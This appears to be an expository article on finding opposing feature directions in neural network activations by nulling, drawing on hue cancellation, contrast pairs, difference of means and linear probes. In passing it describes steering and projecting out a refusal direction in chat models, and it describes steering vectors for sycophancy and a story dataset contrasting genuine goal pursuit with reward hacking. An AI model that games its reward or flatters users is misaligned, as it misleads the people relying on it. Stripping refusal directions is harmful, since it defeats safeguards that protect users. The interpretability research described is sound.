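# Finding opposing feature directions in neural network activations by nulling

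## What nulling means and what it assumes about a network

Nulling measures something by balancing it against its opposite. The experimenter gradually adds an opposing contribution until a reading returns to a chosen reference value. The amount added is the measurement, and whatever was added is an opposite of the thing measured, at least for that reading. Engineers have measured electrical resistance this way since the nineteenth century, and colour scientists adopted the method in the 1950s. It also suits interpretability, the study of what trained neural networks compute internally. There it can be used to find pairs of features that oppose each other inside a network, and to check that concepts with opposite meanings in ordinary language, such as hot and cold, are also opposed in the network.

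### Hue cancellation

Ewald Hering proposed in the nineteenth century that colour sensations come in opposed pairs: yellow and blue, red and green, white and black. People see bluish greens and bluish reds, but not yellowish blues. Dorothea Jameson and Leo Hurvich published measurements of the colour pairs in 1955 and gave the reasoning behind their method in *An Opponent-Process Theory of Color Vision* (Hurvich and Jameson, 1957). If yellow and blue exclude each other, then mixing a yellowish light with one that looks equally blue on its own should cancel the yellowness.

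In the experiment, a viewer looks at a patch of bluish light, such as blue-green. The viewer mixes in yellow light of one fixed wavelength and stops when the patch looks neither blue nor yellow. The energy of the yellow light at that point measures how blue the patch was. Repeating this with patches of many wavelengths gives a curve of blueness across part of the spectrum. Using a fixed blue to cancel a series of yellows gives the matching curve of yellowness. Red and green work the same way. York University's *Hue Cancellation Method* adds a first step in which the experimenter identifies each viewer's unique red, green, yellow and blue.

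The patch usually keeps some colour when its blue is cancelled, rather than turning grey. A blue-green patch, for example, looks green, and Hurvich and Jameson called this surviving colour the "hue remainder". Only certain lights can cancel the blue. The notes to an online simulation by Hanover College give the example of a cyan light at 485 nanometres, whose blue can be removed by adding yellow light but not by adding any amount of red.

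Any null measurement needs a reading, an opponent whose amount the experimenter can adjust, and a reference value at which to stop. In hue cancellation, the reading is the viewer's judgement of blueness, the opponent is the yellow light, and the reference value is "neither blue nor yellow". In a Wheatstone bridge, the classic circuit for measuring an unknown resistance, the reading is the needle of a current meter, the opponent is an adjustable resistor, and the reference value is no current. In both cases, the observer only has to notice when the reading reaches its reference value, and doesn't have to put a number on readings such as "fairly blue". This advantage mostly disappears with a neural network, whose internal states are already numbers. But hue cancellation also identifies yellow, rather than red, as the opponent of blue, and this use of nulling carries over to networks.

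In colour vision, Hurvich and Jameson took the reference value, zero on the yellow-blue scale, to be grey rather than darkness. They assumed that the visual system, without any light, settles into an active equilibrium that people experience as grey. They gave yellow and red a plus sign and blue and green a minus sign, and said that this choice was arbitrary. A network has no sensation of grey to mark zero, so the researcher has to choose its reference point.

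In a later study of colour vision, *Relating cone signals to color appearance*, Knoblauch and Shevell had observers cancel hues while the signal from one class of cone cell varied and the other two stayed constant. Red and green behaved as the classical theory predicts. For yellow and blue, the signal from the short-wavelength cones sometimes opposed the signals from the other cones and sometimes reinforced them. A balance found at one setting may therefore fail at another, and the same could be true in a network.

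### Activations, features and directions

When a neural network processes an input, each layer produces a list of numbers called its activation. The list is a vector, a point in a space with one dimension per number. Most language models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keep a running activation vector for each one. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running vector the residual stream. Each layer takes it as input and adds the result of its computation back to it. Adding a vector to the residual stream is therefore a natural way to experiment on a transformer, because every layer already does the same.

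A feature is a property of the input, or of the model's own state, that the network represents, such as positive sentiment or temperature. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) recount in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that researchers found single neurons seem to respond to several kinds of feature at once. So researchers usually look for a feature in a direction, a vector of length one that can give weight to every entry in the list, rather than in one neuron's entry.

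A feature's strength is measured by the dot product of the activation and the feature's direction, which is calculated by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. When the direction has length one, this is the activation's component along it. *Understanding Inhibition Through Maximally Tense Images* (2024) defines a feature's activation in an image network this way. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a furriness direction. If the activation has a large component along it, the model is representing its input as strongly furry at that layer. Dividing a dot product by the lengths of both vectors gives their cosine similarity, which runs from 1 (same direction) through 0 (perpendicular) to −1 (exactly opposite directions). Vectors with a cosine similarity of −1 are called antipodal.

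The two ends, or poles, of a direction may represent opposite values of one feature. Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2024) found in *Language Models Linearly Represent Sentiment* that a single direction mostly captured sentiment across a range of models and tasks, with positive at one end and negative at the other.

The linear representation hypothesis is the idea that features are directions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) describes networks as having features of the input that correspond to "directions in activation space". Chris Olah later made this more precise in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), where a representation is linear if features combine by addition and a more intense feature is a longer vector in the same direction. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) traces the older intuition behind both texts to word vectors,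 in which "king" minus "queen" roughly equals "man" minus "woman". The survey also notes that such regularities can be patchy, as one well-known set of word vectors got 75% of analogy questions right on earlier tests but under 30% on a larger benchmark.

Put together, these ideas give a working model of an activation:

activation = reference point + sum of (strength × direction)

In symbols, h = m + s₁w₁ + s₂w₂ + …, where m is the activation that counts as neutral, each w is a direction and each s is a strength, which may be negative. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, give this formula as one of several things researchers mean by linear representation. The reading of a feature with direction w, measured from m, is w · (h − m).

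### Hot and cold in three dimensions

Real activations have hundreds or thousands of entries, but three are enough to show the arithmetic. Let the reference point be m = (4, 1, 0) and the temperature direction w = (0.6, 0.8, 0), which has length one because 0.36 + 0.64 = 1. Take two sentences on the same topic, one about something hot and one about something cold, and let the shared topic contribute t = (0, 0, 2). The hot sentence has a temperature strength of 3 and the cold one a strength of −1:

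hot = m + 3w + t = (5.8, 3.4, 2)

cold = m − w + t = (3.4, 0.2, 2)

| Activation | Dot product with w | Reading measured from m |
|---|---|---|
| m | 3.2 | 0 |
| hot | 6.2 | 3 |
| cold | 2.2 | −1 |

The plain dot products are all positive. The one for cold becomes negative only after we subtract the reference point's dot product, 3.2.

Comparing the two activations directly helps even less. Their cosine similarity is 24.4 / √(49.2 × 15.6), or 0.88, so hot and cold look like near-synonyms by this measure. The reference point and topic, which both activations contain in full, contribute 21 of the 24.4 in the dot product, and their overlap with the temperature direction adds 6.4. The opposition itself, 3 × −1, subtracts only 3.

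Something similar happens in trained models. *The Sound of Absence* (2026) tested CLAP and WAVE-7B, two models that place text and audio clips in a common space. When a text said a sound was absent, its vector was at least as close to that of a text saying the sound was present as to that of a paraphrase. In WAVE-7B, negating a statement moved its vector only 0.12 times as far as swapping in a different sound. Negation differs somewhat from a hot-cold opposition, and these are whole-text vectors, not activations from the middle of a network. Still, the result is a good reason not to look for opposites by searching for activations with a cosine of −1.

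### Cancelling by subtraction and by addition

Null by subtraction uses a contrast pair: two inputs that match as closely as possible except in the feature of interest. Subtracting one activation from the other cancels whatever they share. In the example,

hot − cold = (2.4, 3.2, 0) = 4w.

The subtraction cancels both the reference point and the topic, and dividing the result by its length, 4, recovers w. This works without knowing m beforehand. Subtracting in the other order gives −w, so which sentence comes first determines the sign.

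The subtraction doesn't determine how strong the feature was in each sentence. A difference of 4 could come from strengths of 3 and −1, but 10 and 6 would give exactly the same vector, and the "cold" sentence would then be the less hot of two hot ones. Finding a direction along which two inputs differ is therefore not enough to establish an opposite.

Null by addition is closer to what Jameson and Hurvich's viewers did. It starts from one activation and mixes in a candidate opposite until the feature's reading returns to its reference value. Adding −w to the hot activation takes the temperature reading from 3 to 2, then 1, then 0, and three units are enough:

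hot + 3(−w) = (4, 1, 2).

This is m + t, which differs from the reference point by (0, 0, 2). That difference is the residue, and it corresponds to the green that remains when a blue-green loses its blue. Here the residue is the topic, which the nulling was not meant to cancel. Adding any amount of (0, 0, 1) instead would leave the temperature reading unchanged, just as adding red light fails to cancel blue.

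Both kinds of null differ from projecting a direction out, a common operation in interpretability that deletes an activation's entire component along that direction. In the example, projecting out w turns hot and cold into the same vector, (2.08, −1.56, 2), so temperature no longer distinguishes them. This operation doesn't search for an opposing direction or show whether one exists. It also doesn't distinguish between the two poles, since projecting out −w gives the same result as projecting out w. Yao and colleagues make this point about a 2024 study by Arditi and colleagues of refusal, a chat model's habit of declining harmful requests. The length and sign of the study's vector mattered when Arditi and colleagues added it to activations, but only the line it lay on mattered when they projected it out.

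Projection can also miss the neutral point. The projected vector has a dot product of 0 with w, while the reference point m has a dot product of 3.2. Measured from m, both sentences are at −3.2 after projection, which is colder than the cold sentence was before it.

The word "nulling" comes from measurement and colour vision, where Hurvich and Jameson called their procedure "a null method". Interpretability has no standard technique of that name, although most of the methods needed for one exist. On the forum LessWrong, *understanding counterbalanced subtractions* discusses something close to null by subtraction. *Psychophysics of Artificial Neural Networks Questions Classical Hue Cancellation Experiments* (2023) repeats the colour experiment on artificial networks and keeps its original name, hue cancellation. *Understanding Inhibition Through Maximally Tense Images* studies images that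 excite and inhibit one feature at the same time, which is close to null by addition. The "null space" of linear algebra, the set of vectors that a matrix sends to zero, is a different idea.

### What has to be true of the network

The arithmetic above works because the example was built to obey the linear representation hypothesis. A trained network may not obey it. Lee and colleagues argue that whether the hypothesis is true in general is not a well-defined question, and that researchers should ask whether it holds for one feature, in one model, at one layer, over one set of inputs. Nulling needs only this local version to hold. It doesn't hold for some features, such as the days of the week, which certain language models arrange in a circle.

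Features can also interfere with each other. A space with d dimensions has room for only d mutually perpendicular directions. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) explains that researchers suspect networks store many more features than that by letting their directions overlap, which is called superposition. The dot product with w then includes small contributions from other active features. Suppose the topic vector's dot product with w was 0.2 instead of 0. The hot sentence's dot product with w would then be 3.2, and cancelling it would take 3.2 units of −w, which overstates the sentence's temperature. Nulling by subtraction would be unaffected, because both sentences contain the same topic and its overlap with w cancels.

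The example also uses w both to read temperature and to change it. Yao and colleagues stress that these jobs require different kinds of mathematical object, even though software stores both as a list of d numbers. If we double the scale of the first coordinate, the vector that adds one unit of temperature becomes (1.2, 0.8, 0), but the vector that reads temperature must become (0.3, 0.8, 0) to give the same readings, so the two no longer point the same way. They are the same in the example only because of a choice about how to measure lengths and angles. A researcher who trains a classifier to read a feature and then adds the classifier's weights to the activations relies on such a choice, often without stating it.

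The minus sign in the working model means that cold is a negative amount of the same feature that makes the other sentence hot. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) instead writes an activation as a sum of directions in which only a few strengths differ from zero and none is negative, so cold needs its own direction. That direction could be exactly −w. The activations would then be identical, and we could not tell from the formula alone whether the network has one two-sided feature or two one-sided ones.

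Even a perfect null only describes what a researcher can read from an activation, and researchers can often read a property that the network itself doesn't use. Lee and colleagues distinguish the claim that a feature is linearly readable from the claim that later layers rely on it to produce the output. Supporting the second claim requires changing the activation and observing the output.

Finally, the poles must be ones that the network represents. Lee and colleagues describe how Nanda and colleagues used linear classifiers to try to read the state of the board from the activations of a small transformer trained on move sequences from the board game Othello. Classifiers trained to distinguish black discs from white ones were only 62–75% accurate, which looked like evidence against a linear representation. Accuracy rose to 99% when the classifiers instead distinguished the current player's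 discs from the opponent's. The network had organised the board by whose turn it was, even though black and white are the obvious opposites to a person looking at it.

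## Choosing paired inputs so that everything but the feature cancels

A null by subtraction takes four steps: write two inputs that differ only in the feature, record the network's activation for each, subtract one from the other, and average the differences over many such pairs. Both recordings have to come from the same layer and token position. Later layers have added more to the residual stream than earlier ones, so subtracting across layers would leave those additions behind. Comparing different positions would leave a difference between two unrelated words. In the running example, the difference between hot and cold was exactly 4w, or (2.4, 3.2, 0). Real sentences never match this well. A more realistic formula for the difference within pair i is

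dᵢ = gᵢw + eᵢ,

where gᵢ is the gap in the feature's strength and eᵢ is everything else that differs. Averaging over n pairs gives the average gap times w, plus the average of the eᵢ. If the unwanted differences point in unrelated directions from pair to pair, their average shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so a hundred pairs leave about a tenth of it. Any part they have in common stays, however many pairs there are. Suppose every hot sentence is about a beach and every cold one about a mountain village, and that this adds (0, 0, 3) to each difference. The average is then (2.4, 3.2, 3), which has length 5 and a cosine similarity of only 0.8 with w.

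Averaging the differences gives the same vector as subtracting the average cold activation from the average hot one, which is the difference of means. Keeping the pairs separate until the end lets a researcher look at each difference and find the pairs that went wrong.

### From one pair to hundreds

In *Activation Addition*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) built each vector from a single pair of prompts. They padded the shorter prompt until both had the same number of tokens, ran the model on each, and subtracted the activations position by position at one layer. They multiplied the result by a coefficient, typically between 3 and 15, and added it to the activations of a different prompt. GPT-2-XL continued "I hate you because" with an insult, but when they added the "Love" minus "Hate" vector, the continuation was "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever".

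Simple cancellation doesn't explain how some of their pairs worked. Subtracting "I hate talking about weddings" from "I love talking about weddings" steered the model towards weddings, although both prompts mention them. If the topic had cancelled, only the difference between love and hate should have remained. But each layer mixes a word's vector with its context, so the same word can have different activations in the two prompts, and "weddings" after "love" may not cancel "weddings" after "hate".

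Another pair was "I talk about weddings constantly" minus "I do not talk about weddings constantly". The words "do not" push everything after "I" two places to the right, so "weddings" in one prompt lines up with "talk" in the other. The difference therefore still contains the topic of weddings, which it was supposed to cancel. This is a defect when looking for an opposite, though it may be harmless or even useful for someone who only wants more text about weddings.

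Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, replaced the single pair with between 290 and 1,000 pairs for each of seven behaviours, such as refusal and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Each pair is one multiple-choice question written out twice, and the two versions differ only in the final letter, which is the answer that shows the behaviour in one and the other answer in the second. One question asks the model to consent to speaking in more slang, with A for consenting and B for declining. They recorded the activation at the answer letter, took the difference within each pair, and averaged the differences for each behaviour. A single letter can carry a behaviour because Llama 2 7B Chat, when allowed to continue after a letter, typically went on to justify that answer.

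The answer letter is also a confound, an unwanted difference that accompanies the wanted one. A and B are different tokens, so the difference within each pair contains either "A minus B" or "B minus A". If the sycophantic answer were always A, the average would contain the letter as well as the sycophancy. Varying which letter marks the sycophantic answer makes the letter differences cancel. Panickssery and colleagues checked for this problem by plotting the activations along the two directions in which they varied most. The points always separated by letter. If the dataset captures the behaviour, they should also separate by behaviour, and this began about a third of the way through the layers. For refusal in Llama 2 7B Chat, the separation by behaviour appeared abruptly between layers 9 and 10. The same pairs can therefore give a vector for a behaviour at one layer and little more than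 a difference between answer letters at another.

### What "Love" minus "Hate" contains

Steering with a subtraction worked better than adding the "Love" activations alone, but it was not obvious why. ojorgensen (2023), in *Understanding Counterbalanced Subtractions for Better Activation Additions*, argued that the subtraction does several jobs at once. The average activation at a given layer is far from zero, so the activation for "Love" is a large common centre plus something about love, and the activation for "Hate" is the same centre plus something about hate:

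(centre + love) − (centre + hate) = love − hate.

Subtracting the activation for "hate" from the activation for "love" removes the centre that the two activations share. Any other partner for "love" would also remove it, as would subtracting the average activation of a dataset. But the love − hate vector also contains "less hate". If love and hate are the two ends of one axis, "less hate" is more of the same feature. If they are separate features, the vector adds one and takes away the other. For example, if their directions are perpendicular and equally strong, love − hate has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with love and −0.71 with hate. The subtraction produces a usable vector in both cases, so it can't establish whether love and hate are one feature or two.

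A partner can also isolate one feature from others that usually come with it. ojorgensen averaged GPT-2 XL's activations over short stories in three genres and listed the eight words most strongly promoted by each average. The lists for fantasy, science fiction and sports were nearly the same, beginning with "unthinkable", "enormous" and "massive". After subtracting the centre, the fantasy list included "Elven" and "warrior", and the science fiction list included "cosmic" and "interstellar", but the sports list had only vague words such as "swirling" and "clenched". Subtracting an average over stories of many genres instead produced "scoreboard", "spectators" and "Wembley" for sports, because both averages came from stories and the features common to stories cancelled. ojorgensen presents this as anecdotal evidence from one layer of one model, and had not run a systematic experiment.

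### Opposites, absences, negations and neutral text

The partner decides what cancels, so the same input gives a different direction with each kind of partner. Suppose a positive review and a negative one both count as opinionated, and a neutral sentence doesn't. Let w be the sentiment direction and a the direction for "this text gives an opinion", perpendicular to w:

positive = m + 3w + 2a

negative = m − 3w + 2a

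neutral = m

Three subtractions are then possible:

positive − negative = 6w

positive − neutral = 3w + 2a

average of positive and negative − neutral = 2a

Only subtracting opposites, positive minus negative, gives pure sentiment. Positive minus neutral has a cosine similarity of 0.83 with w because it mixes sentiment with having an opinion at all. Averaging the two poles before subtracting the neutral sentence removes sentiment entirely. Two papers from the same group use different names for these subtractions, so comparing results requires checking the formulas. *The Geometry of Conceptors in Neural-Activation Spaces* (Triantafyllopoulos, Cho and colleagues, 2026) calls positive minus negative "bipolar" and positive minus neutral "unipolar". The earlier paper, *Conceptors for Semantic Steering* (2026), calls positive minus negative "unipolar", because adding that vector pushes only towards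 one pole, and uses "bipolar" for the average of both poles minus neutral text.

Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues measured how much the partner matters. They wrote matched sentences on 24 topics for each of three concepts. For sentiment, each topic had a positive sentence, a negative one and two kinds of neutral sentence. They computed a difference of means from some topics, then measured what share of the squared length of the held-out topics' difference lay along it. A share of 100% means the two differences lie on the same line. The table gives the results for five language models, with the film topic as the example.

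| Partner for "I found the film wonderfully engaging" | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-3B | Gemma-2-9B | Gemma-2-2B | OLMo-3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I found the film painfully dull" | 24.4% | 22.3% | 35.1% | 40.8% | 19.0% |
| "I watched the film in the evening" | 52.6% | 65.9% | 42.0% | 37.3% | 11.1% |
| "I had no strong feelings about the film" | 87.7% | 92.9% | 79.6% | 75.6% | 17.0% |

In four of the five models, the direction carried over best when the partner stated a lack of feeling. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues scored each kind of partner on its own differences, so the scores don't show which kind finds sentiment best. If the sentences about having no strong feelings repeat similar phrasing from topic to topic, a direction for that phrasing would carry over well even if it didn't track sentiment. The opposites may score low partly because each left-out sentiment topic supplies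 just one pair, and "engaging" and "dull" differ in ways that the opposites for another topic don't.

Negated partners have the same weakness. For depression, the symptom sentence "My usual hobbies have lost all their appeal" has two partners, an explicit denial saying that the hobbies have not lost their ordinary appeal and an opposite saying that they bring excitement and delight. In Llama-3.1-8B, the carry-over was 80.3% with the denial and 23.1% with the opposite. The denial keeps most of the symptom sentence's words and adds "not", so some of its carry-over may come from the negation itself. Negating a sentence also doesn't always give its opposite, since something that isn't hot may be lukewarm.

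Aljaafari, Valentino and Freitas (2026), in *Is Inference Mediated by Distinct Semantic Structures in LLMs?*, compared negation with opposites more directly. They took sentences such as "The company hired new engineers" and made one change of meaning to each, producing 1,800 pairs across six kinds of change. Negation ("did not hire") and an antonym ("fired") both contradict the original statement. A classifier given only the difference in activations could identify which of the six changes had caused it 84.8–99% of the time across four models, compared with about 17% by guessing. This suggests that the activations reflect more than the contradiction. The sets of directions for different changes overlapped only partly. Some of the accuracy may come from recognising words such as "not", which is a reason to avoid pairs where only one side contains such a word.

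Unrelated neutral text is the easiest partner to find, but it cancels the least. In some experiments, Turner and colleagues paired "weddings" with a blank space, which removes the common centre but leaves everything that distinguishes a word from a blank. Subtracting a large neutral corpus can also leave unwanted features in the vector. *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure* (2026) describes building vectors for mathematical concepts by subtracting a single corpus of generic mathematics. At high strength, these vectors made 94% of the output words connectives such as "So", "Therefore" and "Then", while random directions of comparable strength did not have this effect. The subtraction had left the style of a derivation in the vectors.

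### The same story told for both poles

In *From Stories to Features*, Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026) paired concepts with their opposites on a large scale. They define a feature by a concept and its antagonist, on the grounds that a concept alone doesn't fix a direction. Honesty opposed to lying and honesty opposed to tactful silence would be different features. For each pair, a person only has to supply a sentence or two describing the contrast. For genuine goal pursuit and reward hacking, the description contrasts an agent that works towards the intended objective with one that gets credit by exploiting the reward system.

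A language model then invents a setup and writes two stories from it, one for each pole, with the same cast and progression of events. Each pair of concepts has stories in five languages and ten genres, including letters, fables and news reports, with ten setups for each combination and two models as writers. That makes 1,000 stories per pole. With 1,036 pairs of concepts, chosen for their relevance to AI safety, the dataset has 2,072,000 stories and cost about $500 to generate.

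Scherbakov and colleagues extracted vectors from six models with 8 to 9 billion parameters. They ran each story through a model, discarded the first 50 tokens, and averaged the activations at a given layer over the rest. Averaging over each story meant they didn't have to line up individual words. They then subtracted the antagonist average from the concept average.

Another test added the same text to both sides to see whether it would cancel. In one version, an introduction named both poles before each story. The resulting vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.972 with those from the stories alone in the Qwen3-8B family. The lowest average for any format tested in that family was 0.918. Vectors for concepts about how a response is written, such as verbosity or mentioning one's own training, changed direction more between formats than vectors for concepts such as comforting and tormenting.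 When a concept is about how a response is written, the format of the text is part of the feature, so a researcher can't treat it as background.

The number of stories affected classification and direction differently. Scherbakov and colleagues measured classification by the probability that a concept story scores higher along the vector than an antagonist story, where guessing would give 0.5. The ranges are typical values across three models.

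| Stories per pole | Correct ranking of new stories | Cosine similarity between two independent vectors |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.81–0.93 | 0.39–0.47 |
| 128 | 0.985–0.997 | 0.91–0.93 |
| 500 | not reported | 0.994–0.995 |

With eight stories, two vectors for the same feature could both sort most stories correctly while pointing in quite different directions. Good classification is therefore weak evidence that a subtraction gives the right direction. This matters for nulling because a candidate opposite has to point along that direction.

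These numbers also hint at how much matching helps. If each estimate is the true difference plus random noise, the expected cosine similarity between two independent estimates is roughly nk/(nk + 1), where n is the number of stories and k is a constant that reflects signal strength. The values for eight stories imply a k of around 0.1, which correctly predicts 0.91–0.93 for 128 stories but predicts only about 0.98 for 500. The measured value for 500 is at least 0.994, which corresponds to about a quarter of the predicted noise. The two poles were sampled separately for 8 and 128 stories, but for 500 each story was kept with its matched partner. Matching is a likely reason for the improvement, though Scherbakov and colleagues did not test this.

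They argue against comparing one concept with many others at once. A 2026 study by Sofroniew and colleagues obtained each emotion's vector by subtracting the average of all the other emotions. Most emotions on such a list are negative, so "calm" minus the rest would largely be "pleasant minus unpleasant", and it would change with the list. Stories written separately for each emotion could also differ in topic and style. This argument rests on reasoning rather than an experiment, but a numerical example illustrates it. If calm scores 1 for pleasantness and −2 for agitation, and the other emotions average −3 and 0, the difference is 4 in pleasantness and only −2 in agitation.

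Naming an antagonist makes the contrast definite, but the pair may still differ in more than the intended feature. Fear is both more agitated and less pleasant than calm, so a calm–fear vector can also carry pleasantness. A steering example in *From Stories to Features* suggests that it does. When the researchers added their calm–fear vector to Llama-3.1-8B and asked about the future, the response began "I'm excited to share", which is positive but not calm.

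The vector also depends somewhat on which model wrote the stories. Vectors extracted separately from the two writer models' stories had a cosine similarity of only about 0.87, compared with about 0.95 for vectors extracted separately for different languages. Even so, a vector extracted from one writer's stories ranked the other's correctly at least 99.3% of the time.

### What survives the subtraction

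*AutoLexSteer* (2026) notes that the two sides of a contrast often differ by accident in length, syntax, shared vocabulary, answer format and task framing. Each of these differences can end up in the vector, and each produces different symptoms when it does.

| Unwanted difference | How it shows | How to reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Longer texts score higher even when the feature is absent | Match token counts, or make each side the longer one equally often |
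| Wording | The vector favours particular words, or fails on paraphrases | Vary the vocabulary and swap repeated phrases between sides |
| Token position | The difference reflects which word each prompt had reached | Record at the same word in both inputs, after the part that differs |
| Topic imbalance | The vector has a high cosine similarity with the difference between two topics | Write both sides for every topic |
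| Style or format | The vector rotates when the format changes, or steering alters the style | Keep the format the same within pairs and vary it between them |

Topic imbalance can make steering vectors much less effective. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) reports a test on ten concepts from AxBench, a steering benchmark. The baseline method subtracted an overall average instead of using matched partners. With a natural balance of topics, its vectors scored 0.565. When about 90% of the examples came from one group of topics, the score fell to 0.306, and the vectors' cosine similarity with the topic direction reached 0.849, which means that about 72% of a typical vector's squared length lay along that direction. Projecting the known topic direction out of the difference raised the score to 0.583, which is good evidence that the topic caused the drop.

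The more closely the pairs match, the more of them you need. Scherbakov and colleagues found that vectors took more stories to become reproducible when the stories for the two poles used similar words. Truthfulness versus lying and loyalty versus betrayal were among the slowest. Different vocabulary makes the poles easier to separate, but the vector may then reflect the words rather than the feature, a problem that closely matched pairs avoid.

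A set of sentences about temperature shows how these problems arise in practice:

| Hot input | Cold partner | What remains besides temperature |
|---|---|---|
| The soup was hot when it arrived. | The soup was cold when it arrived. | Pleasantness, because most people want soup hot |
| The lemonade was hot when it arrived. | The lemonade was cold when it arrived. | Unpleasantness, because most people want lemonade cold |
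| The curry was hot when it arrived. | The curry was cold when it arrived. | Spiciness, the other meaning of "hot" |
| The sand burned our feet. | Snow covered the village. | Beach and village, and nearly every word |
| The soup was hot. | The soup, which the waiter had forgotten, was cold. | Length, syntax and the waiter's mistake |
| The soup was hot. | The soup was not hot. | Negation, with a partner that may be lukewarm |
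| The soup was hot. | The soup came in a bowl. | Whether the sentence mentions temperature at all |

The soup and lemonade pairs at the top work only when used together. If p is the direction for pleasantness, the soup pair might give 4w + 2p and the lemonade pair 4w − 2p, and their average is 4w. The researcher can't remove pleasantness from either pair by editing the sentence, because people prefer hot soup and cold lemonade, but can cancel it by choosing two topics with opposite preferences and averaging them. The curry pair is matched just as closely, word for word, but fails because "hot" can also mean spicy and "cold" has no corresponding second meaning.

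In these sentences, the activation is best recorded at "arrived" or the full stop. Language models like GPT-2 compute a token's activation from that token and the ones before it, so the difference between the two activations at "soup" is exactly zero. At "hot" and "cold", the difference includes the identity of the words. At "arrived", both inputs have the same token at the same position, so any difference comes from earlier in the sentence.

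Before averaging, the researcher can compare each pair's difference with the average of all the others. The curry pair might have a low cosine similarity, and a pair with its sides swapped by mistake would have a negative one. This check misses anything that all the pairs have in common. The differences from a hundred pairs about soup, tea and baths would be very similar, and the researcher would need the lemonade example to see that they partly reflected comfort.

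## Estimating the direction from activations

One way to estimate a direction from recorded activations is to average the differences between matched pairs. Researchers also train classifiers, look for the direction in which the differences are largest, search for a direction that gives the two halves of each pair opposite readings, or train a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on a large body of unlabelled text. These methods can produce different directions even from the same data, and some of them don't identify which end is hot and which is cold.

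### Averages and classifiers

The difference of means is

d = μ⁺ − μ⁻,

where μ⁺ is the average activation of the hot sentences and μ⁻ that of the cold ones. It takes no training, only labels that sort the inputs into two sets. With matched pairs, it is also the single vector that brings the cold activations closest to their hot partners, measured by average squared distance. The opposite pole is −d, which leads from the average hot sentence to the average cold one. If the second set was neutral text instead, −d leads only to neutral, and nothing in the formula reveals this. The vector can also overshoot. Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2025), in *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models*, a survey of more than 130 papers, cite a finding by Im and Li that adding such a vector to examples that are already positive greatly reduces performance.

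A linear probe is usually a logistic regression,

p(x) = σ(θ · x + b),

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training adjusts θ and b to minimise cross-entropy, a penalty that grows when the probe gives a high probability to the wrong label. It needs labels but not pairs. The direction θ is perpendicular to the boundary between the two sets. Swapping the labels turns θ into −θ, so a probe always places its two classes at opposite ends of one line. It would do the same for hot sentences and sentences about tax law.

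*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) explains why the two estimates can differ. The difference of means depends only on the two averages, while the probe uses every training activation and can separate the sets better when the averages don't represent them well. But the direction that best separates the sets isn't always the feature's direction.

### How a probe tilts

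Take a space with two dimensions, and let temperature lie along w = (1, 0), with a strength of 1 for hot sentences and −1 for cold ones. A second property, how much the sentence is about food, lies along f = (0.6, 0.8). The two directions overlap, with a cosine similarity of 0.6. Food strength is measured from its average, and three pairs of sentences have these activations:

| Food strength | Hot sentence | Cold sentence |
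|---|---|---|
| −5 | (−2, −4) | (−4, −4) |
| 0 | (1, 0) | (−1, 0) |
| 5 | (4, 4) | (2, 4) |

The difference of means is (2, 0), which is exactly the temperature direction. But projecting onto this direction gives −2 for the first hot sentence and 2 for the last cold one, so two of the six sentences fall on the wrong side of zero. A probe trained for long enough without a penalty on its length converges to the direction (0.8, −0.6), which is perpendicular to the food direction f. Its dot product is 0.8 with every hot sentence and −0.8 with every cold one. The probe classifies every sentence correctly because its tilt of about 37 degrees away from temperature removes the effect of food.

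*The Geometry of Truth* (2023) describes this as a weakness of logistic regression for finding feature directions, and proposes "mass-mean probing" instead. Mass-mean probing uses the difference of means as the direction, and corrects for the covariance of the data (how its entries vary together) when classifying. Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, distinguish the direction that separates two classes from the direction an activation has to move along to change class. The two are the same when the other features are perpendicular to the feature of interest, but can differ when they aren't.

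Nulling with the probe direction gives a different result from nulling with w. The hot sentence at (1, 0) contains no excess food. Subtracting 0.8 units of the probe direction brings the probe's reading to zero but leaves the activation at (0.36, 0.48), which is 0.6f, so it removes the temperature but adds food. Subtracting one unit of w instead leaves (0, 0), which removes the temperature without adding food.

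Suppose food also correlates with temperature in the data, because people write about hot meals more often than cold ones. If the food strengths are −4, 1 and 6 for hot sentences and −6, −1 and 4 for cold ones, the difference of means becomes (3.2, 1.6). It now includes food as well as temperature, and its cosine similarity with w is only 0.89. The probe stays at (0.8, −0.6), so the two estimates have a cosine similarity of 0.45 with each other, and neither aligns with w. Matching the pairs on food would realign the difference of means with w but wouldn't correct the probe, which was already misaligned in the balanced data.

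Regularisation and rescaling also affect the probe's direction. Many researchers add regularisation, a penalty on the length of θ. With equal numbers of hot and cold sentences, a very strong penalty moves the direction towards the difference of means. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) uses regularisation and also rescales every entry of the activation to mean zero and variance one before training. The probe's weights then apply to the rescaled activations, so a researcher has to convert the weights before adding them to raw activations.

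An early experiment by Fabien, a researcher at SaferAI, suggests that tilting or something like it happens in practice. Fabien looked for a gender direction in GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter language model, and tested each candidate by swapping the activations' component along it between sentences such as "but her favorite color is" and "but his favorite color is". Ordinary probes missed the information that the model used to choose the next word. RLACE, a slower method that looks for the direction whose removal most confuses a classifier, did much better. In later runs on other models, the difference of means performed almost as well as RLACE with a tiny fraction of the compute.

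### The first principal component

Principal component analysis finds the direction in which a set of vectors varies most. Applied to the pair differences dᵢ, it picks the unit vector v that maximises

(v · d₁)² + (v · d₂)² + … + (v · dₙ)².

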